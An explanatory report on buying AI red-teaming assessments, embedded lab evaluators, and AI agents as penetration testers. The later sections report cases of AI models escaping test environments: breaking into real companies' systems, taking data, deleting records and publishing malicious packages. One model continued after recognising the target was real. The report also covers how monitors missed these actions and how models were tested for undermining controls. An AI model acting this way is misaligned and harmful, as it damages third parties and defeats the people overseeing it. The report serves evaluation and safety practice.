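But the levels mostly describe an audit's length and access rather than the auditor's skill. A poor auditor could spend six months with full access and still miss an obvious flaw. The paper calls for accreditation to deal with this. Many of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in recommending more audits.

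### What a clean report means

A report that lists no serious flaws could mean that the system is safe or that the test was weak. CSET illustrates this with a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are useful for testing the building's doors, but they would make employees suspicious of a tester trying to talk their way in. If the tools don't suit the bank's priorities, the test can give it a false sense of security.

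A clean report should be much more reassuring when it comes from a strong assessor. Suppose that half of all claims assistants have a serious flaw, which a strong assessor finds 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. Neither raises false alarms.

| Out of 100 assistants | Strong assessor | Weak assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the assessor finds the flaw | 45 | 15 |
| Flawed, with a clean report | 5 | 35 |
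| Sound, with a clean report | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a clean report hides a flaw | 9% | 41% |

If the insurer thinks its assessor is equally likely to be strong or weak, the chance is 29%. The weak assessor issues more clean reports, 85 compared with 55, which could make it more popular with clients who dislike bad news.

### Is this a market for lemons?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only for a car of average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

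The same could happen with assessments. At £1,600 a day, the insurer's 24-day test costs £38,400 and the 12-day version costs £19,200. Suppose the full test is worth £45,000 to the insurer and the short one £20,000. If the insurer can't tell which it is being offered and thinks each equally likely, it should pay at most £32,500. A firm would lose money doing the full test at that price, so only the short test would remain on sale, even though the insurer would have been willing to pay for the full one.

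In a related argument, Brundage and colleagues say that careless AI developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less on safety work.

Akerlof's model only partly fits assessments. A car's owner knows about its faulty gearbox, but an assessor who misses a flaw doesn't know it is there. A weak firm may sincerely believe that its list of prompts is a thorough test, so exposing dishonest firms wouldn't be enough.

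Unlike someone who buys a bad car, someone who buys a bad assessment may never find out that it was bad. If nobody attacks the insurer's assistant, a weak test looks the same as a strong one. Economists call services like this credence goods, meaning that customers can't judge their quality even after buying them, as with many car repairs and medical treatments.

Some buyers don't want a thorough test. A company whose customers demand a report may prefer a cheap one that finds no problems. The company isn't deceived when it gets such a report, but the customers who rely on it lose out.

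Clients such as Meta have paid for long, careful assessments, so the market hasn't collapsed in the way the simplest version of the model predicts. Large buyers can hire two firms, employ people who understand the results, and rehire firms that did well.

Smaller buyers can also test an assessor by planting flaws, as a developer could with freelancers. If the insurer planted three flaws in a copy of its assistant, an assessor with a 90% chance of finding each would find all three 73% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would do so less than 3% of the time. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and the insurer may not have the skill to create them.

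### OWASP's criteria for choosing a firm

In February 2026, OWASP published a buyers' guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. It covers services and automated tools, and is meant to help buyers distinguish serious adversarial testing from offerings limited to jailbreaks.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the good signs include:

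- attacks over several turns of conversation that the client can reproduce
- custom tests that produce new findings
- people who check the most serious findings
- reports that explain what a technical failure would mean for the business

The warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests limited to the model's text output.

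The guide sets different tests for simple and advanced systems. A firm should test simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that retrieve documents, with long conversations, false identities and attacks on retrieval. It should also measure how often jailbreaks work and how serious any leaks are. Advanced systems use tools, keep memories or contain several agents. For these, the firm should also test whether an ordinary user's agent can be tricked into calling an administrator's tool and whether an attacker can plant instructions in memory, and measure how often the agent makes unsafe tool calls.

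OWASP also wants logs that let the client replay an attack step by step, and scores whose calculation the client can check. An attack that worked once may fail when replayed, so a buyer should also ask how many times it was tried and how many times it succeeded.

Suppose the insurer receives two proposals for its claims assistant.

> Firm A: Our platform will run 12,000 attacks against your assistant's chat window, covering every OWASP category. Within five days you will receive a security score out of 100 and, if you score above 80, a certificate to show your customers. The price is £8,000.

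> Firm B: Two testers will each spend nine days attacking a copy of your assistant. They will use two customer accounts, real document uploads and an email tool that cannot send outside the test system. They will try each promising attack 50 times, report successes and attempts, and check every serious finding by hand. We will not test your cloud configuration. The price is £28,800.

| Criterion | Firm A | Firm B |
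|---|---|---|
| Attacks suited to this system | No sign of any | Yes |
| Actions as well as answers | No | Yes |
| Human check of serious findings | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Results the client can reproduce | Unexplained score | Success rates, but no mention of logs |
| Long conversations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Handling of the client's data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Firm B's proposal is much better, though the insurer should ask about the last two rows before signing. Firm A's service might still be worth buying as a cheap check after each software update, but its certificate would be close to worthless because the test reaches the document uploads and the email tool only through the chat window.

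Firms can read public checklists too, so Firm A could copy Firm B's promises into its next proposal without changing how it works. The insurer should therefore ask both firms for a sanitised report from a similar job, the names of the people who would do the work, and an example of an attack they invented. These are harder to fake than a promise, although a firm will choose its best report.

In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), the German penetration testing firm usd points out another gap in OWASP's guide, which it thinks concentrates too much on AI and too little on the websites, logins and data flows around it. If usd is right, a buyer who relied on the guide alone might not notice that Firm B leaves out cloud configuration, where SRLabs once found administrator credentials.

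usd also finds the split between simple and advanced systems too crude, and the insurer's assistant shows why. It mainly answers questions about documents, which sounds simple, but it can send email. The insurer should classify it by the most damaging thing it can do.

### Vendors' own warning lists

usd's third criticism, that OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools, is also an argument for hiring usd, which sells the work of human testers. Vendors' advice to buyers often has this slant.

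Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) warns against vendors who generate attacks with the model they are protecting, rely on that model's own safety training, or treat AI security as ordinary cybersecurity. It then recommends Gray Swan's runtime defence and automated attacker, and its contest platform as a source of attacks. The warning about ordinary cybersecurity counts against consultancies that compete with Gray Swan.

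That warning is also partly wrong. Gray Swan calls most traditional rules "secondary concerns", but the insurer's assistant mostly needs ordinary application security tests. The list also treats supply-chain tests as irrelevant to companies that use a model through an outside provider. Such a company can skip tests of how the provider trained the model, but its own file parser and software libraries could still be outdated or malicious.

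XBOW lists ten red flags in testing by AI, including single-agent designs and AI added to an older product. These two favour a company that sells autonomous testing built around AI from the start. XBOW's other advice, such as asking for a real customer's report and distrusting claims of zero false positives, is more neutral.

The advice that competitors agree on is probably the most reliable. XBOW and OWASP both tell buyers to demand enough detail to reproduce a finding. Gray Swan and usd sell very different services, but both say tests should fit the client's own system. XBOW and Gray Swan both distrust vendors who advertise coverage of OWASP's list of top risks, as Firm A does.

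### Accreditation and law

A buyer who can't judge a firm might rely on someone else's judgement. The clearest example is CREST's accreditation for firms that test AI systems, but only four firms held it in November 2026. An insurer that required it would have four firms to choose from, and some might be unavailable.

CREST's requirement that firms hold or apply for ordinary penetration testing accreditation should help exclude those that only know how to write prompts. But accreditation covers the firm rather than each job, so an accredited firm could still send its least experienced staff, or sell a 12-day test to a client that needs 24 days. Personal certifications cover the individual tester, but they don't show how much time the tester's employer will allow.

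Public bodies have mostly helped in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI test some frontier models themselves before release, which gives developers an assessor that isn't selling a service. CBEST and TIBER-EU set standards for tests that imitate real attacks on financial firms. The insurer can't learn from either approach which firm is good at attacking a claims assistant.

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier labs, and a body to oversee those auditors, modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors. Congress created that regulator after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen both fees. The regulator's inspectors have since repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes, which suggests that oversight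 helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Two sets of legal rules now call for outside assessors, but only at AI developers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An annual independent audit of compliance | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Model evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders | Voluntary, with many signatories but not Meta as of January 2026 |

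*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Illinois law SB 315, which requires a developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with that section of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first US state law to require such audits.

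A compliance auditor would presumably not need to try any jailbreaks to confirm that a developer had published the required framework. The law may therefore create more work for audit firms than for assessors, though a good auditor would want some evidence that the safeguards work.

The EU code is closer to an assessor's work because it calls for evaluations of the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues say that developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. But the requirement for outside evaluators depends partly on whether a developer can find qualified ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, so a developer might claim, perhaps truthfully, that nobody suitable was available.

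Neither rule covers the insurer, which builds on someone else's model.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Frontier labs have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

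Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, even though they worked on site. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both labs have since announced larger arrangements, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

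| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risks | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
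| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators shouldn't own shares or depend on Anthropic financially | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

Anthropic gives METR more freedom than it gives its other evaluators, who get less access and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't block the team's conclusions.

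OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as a first phase that meets its separate commitment under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

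An assessment with a narrow scope can still be useful if readers know how narrow it is. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of a clean report will be able to see what Apollo didn't examine.

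Apollo also has a stake in this kind of work. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument favours Apollo, but it is sound, because nobody can find a flaw in a company's internal controls by testing only the product it sells.

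Redactions are harder for readers to judge, because a lab could remove a dangerous technical detail or the most embarrassing finding and the page would look the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

METR's earlier work is an example of good disclosure. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can check what changed after Anthropic responded.

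The rules on conflicts of interest leave open who pays for assessments. Brundage and colleagues say that assessment organisations generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from labs. They list alternatives such as an industry levy or payment by insurers, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence about which would work.

The risk of losing access may put more pressure on assessors than money does. Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR presumably stays only as long as Anthropic allows. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. An organisation that took no money from either lab could still hesitate to publish a harsh finding if it expected to lose access.

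## AI models as security testers and the effect on human assessors

The strongest public evidence that an AI model can do a penetration tester's work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built, in every completed run and without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

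The models started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's Windows systems. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research department's main administrator. In earlier tests AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

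The test conditions helped the models. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is very good evidence that these models can take over a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. It doesn't show whether they could avoid being caught.

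An earlier trial suggests that avoiding detection is harder for AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI labs, reports that the model averaged 100% success on network attack tasks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra later beat AISI's hardened network, so either the two testers define "hardened" differently or the head start mattered.

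Network attack skills would be useful for testing the insurer's servers, logins and permissions, but this is only part of assessing an AI product. A model can check whether it has the right password hash, but someone still has to decide whether the assistant's promise of cover is binding and which flaws the insurer should repair first, and identify what the test left out.

### People compared with AI agents

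AISI didn't report how human testers would do on the same network, so we can't calculate a saving from the $168. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers scored their findings for severity and technical difficulty. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, ran in two versions. The table counts ten hours of work for each.

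| Tester | Valid findings | Invalid findings | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 | $590 |
| Median professional | 6.5 | 0 | 59.0 | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 5 | 53.2 | $182 |

The second place and the $18 hourly cost reported in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The $18 version came seventh, and almost half its findings were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average US penetration tester's salary. It would still be much cheaper than a consultancy charging £1,600 a day, or roughly $270 an hour.

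ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. It reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that people had given up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page.

The researchers then gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. So its main weakness was identifying what to look for, more than carrying out the attack. All the models in this study are more than a year old, and newer ones may have largely overcome these problems.

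More recent cost comparisons often don't measure the work of human testers. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) puts an AI tester's cost on a practice network at $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding. Its estimate that a junior tester would cost 10 to 21 times as much in total is based on an assumed hourly rate and number of hours. Its comparison of the same model with and without the surrounding software is more useful. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 31 confirmed findings for $112 with that software and 18 for $149 without it, a difference a buyer would miss by asking only which model a vendor uses.

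The result of a single run can also be misleading. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs against one target, which the most reliable model fully exploited 85% of the time. A client who bought one run from that model would have a 15% chance of an incomplete result. Software can easily repeat an attack, though, and an agent that ran each one 100 times would give the insurer the success rates that OSAI and GAIPT don't teach people to measure.

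### The evidence on AI applications

No public study seems to have given people and AI agents the same AI product to test and compared their findings, false alarms, time and cost. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 language model challenges. Automated approaches solved the challenge 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

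"Automated" here means that people used scripts to send their attacks, and in 54% of these cases they also attacked by hand. People chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled or more determined. The way the researchers sorted sessions also made the gap look bigger. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up after three tries lowered the manual success rate. On some challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with scripts. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the challenge platform and sells automated testing.

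*AIRTBench* (2025) gives models the same challenges and instructions as Dreadnode's human users. The best model solved 61% of 70 challenges, while 41% of the people in the other study never solved any. Many of those people were casual visitors, so the two figures can't be used to compare models with working assessors. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites research in which the best AI attackers matched experienced human red teamers, though that research covered jailbreaking models, not testing products. The contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* did better than a program only when their results were pooled, and that program is now more than a year old.

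*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes Dreadnode's newer product, which goes further than scripts. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them, scores the answers and writes up the results. The company claims this cuts weeks of work to hours. In its case study, the agent achieved a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without anyone writing code. That saves a lot of labour, but Llama Scout is an older model and was tested in isolation. The insurer would still need someone to notice that a claimant's own address is on the email tool's approved list.

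### How firms are responding

In SANS's survey of practitioners, 61% said they use AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the red team work AI does or whether the tests got better. A tester who uses a chatbot to tidy a report could count the same as one who lets an agent attack a network overnight.

Consultancies also need permission to use the most capable tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security professionals. The higher level, Daybreak Red, offered a model that answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A small firm without approval could therefore fall behind even if its staff are very good.

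The consultancy SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it would bring Daybreak Red to its clients. It also sells assessments of AI systems, so it may use OpenAI's models to test products built on OpenAI's models. Like METR, it will depend on a lab for access. SpecterOps also helped AISI build the network that OpenAI's models beat later that month. Its involvement probably made little difference to the result, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and an older OpenAI model failed every time.

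SpecterOps still keeps a person in charge in one of its own tools, an assistant for security tests that start from a foothold. Van Tuyl (2026) explains in *Sage* that the assistant plans tasks and waits for the tester's approval.

Investors are also backing companies that sell more autonomous testing, such as RunSybil. Horizon3.ai sells it too, but has advertised for an experienced human attacker. A company that sells automated attacks still needs people to invent and check them, though perhaps not many.

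### When a test reaches real systems

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the outside firm whose test environments were involved. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, and Anthropic says the same partner built all four tests.

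| Claude model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that it was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
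| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In July Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

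Assessors who use agents therefore need some skills that the exams described earlier barely cover, including how to isolate a test. An instruction in a prompt doesn't disconnect a machine from the internet, so someone has to test every route to it before the attack begins. For the insurer, isolation means testing a copy of the assistant with invented customers and an email tool that can't send anything outside.

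Some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access and the model took unauthorised actions. In such tests, assessors have to state which systems the agent may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases did this. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model continued much less often.

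The network itself should block everything outside the agreed scope, because written limits aren't enough. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

Monitoring failed as well. The earliest case happened in January, but Anthropic found none of the cases until it searched old records in July, and its first search missed one. Anthropic has since tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors therefore need to check actions and network traffic too. In Lin and colleagues' study, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it, while the university's IT staff watched the network. No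 agent went outside the agreed targets.

Assessors also need a plan for telling victims. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Four days is fairly quick for a company investigating its own mistake, but a long time to leave stolen passwords in use. A contract could name the person who must call the victim and set a deadline in hours.

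### Will human assessors be replaced?

The AISI result supports the prediction that AI will replace much of the work on networks, and Dreadnode's agent suggests that AI will also replace much of the work of running standard attacks on models. The recent fall in job postings for penetration testers weakly supports the prediction, but CyberSN's figures don't show that AI caused the fall.

If agents took over 12 of the 18 days that the insurer's assessor spends attacking the system, the whole job would need 12 days of human work instead of 24, and the fee might fall from £38,400 to about £19,200 plus computing costs. Each assessor could do twice as many jobs, so the profession would shrink unless clients bought at least twice as many assessments. The prediction that more assessors will be needed depends largely on how much demand rises when the price falls, which nobody seems to have measured.

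False alarms could create extra work. If a company ran the cheaper version of ARTEMIS on 50 similar networks, it would get about 550 findings, 250 of them wrong, and someone would have to check them all. This is a less convincing reason to expect lasting growth, because newer agents will probably make fewer mistakes and check their own findings better.

For now, the evidence best supports the prediction that people will move towards scoping and judgment. ARTEMIS did better once people told it what to look for, and the accidents show how much damage can follow when nobody sets or enforces the limits of a test. But these studies don't show that AI agents will always need such help. The models that failed AISI's test and those that passed it came out only months apart.

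Using AI agents for security testing could also make it harder to train new assessors. People often learn to judge which flaws matter by doing routine tests, which are the easiest to hand to an agent. Firms that want experienced assessors in five years may have to pay beginners to do some work that software could do more cheaply.
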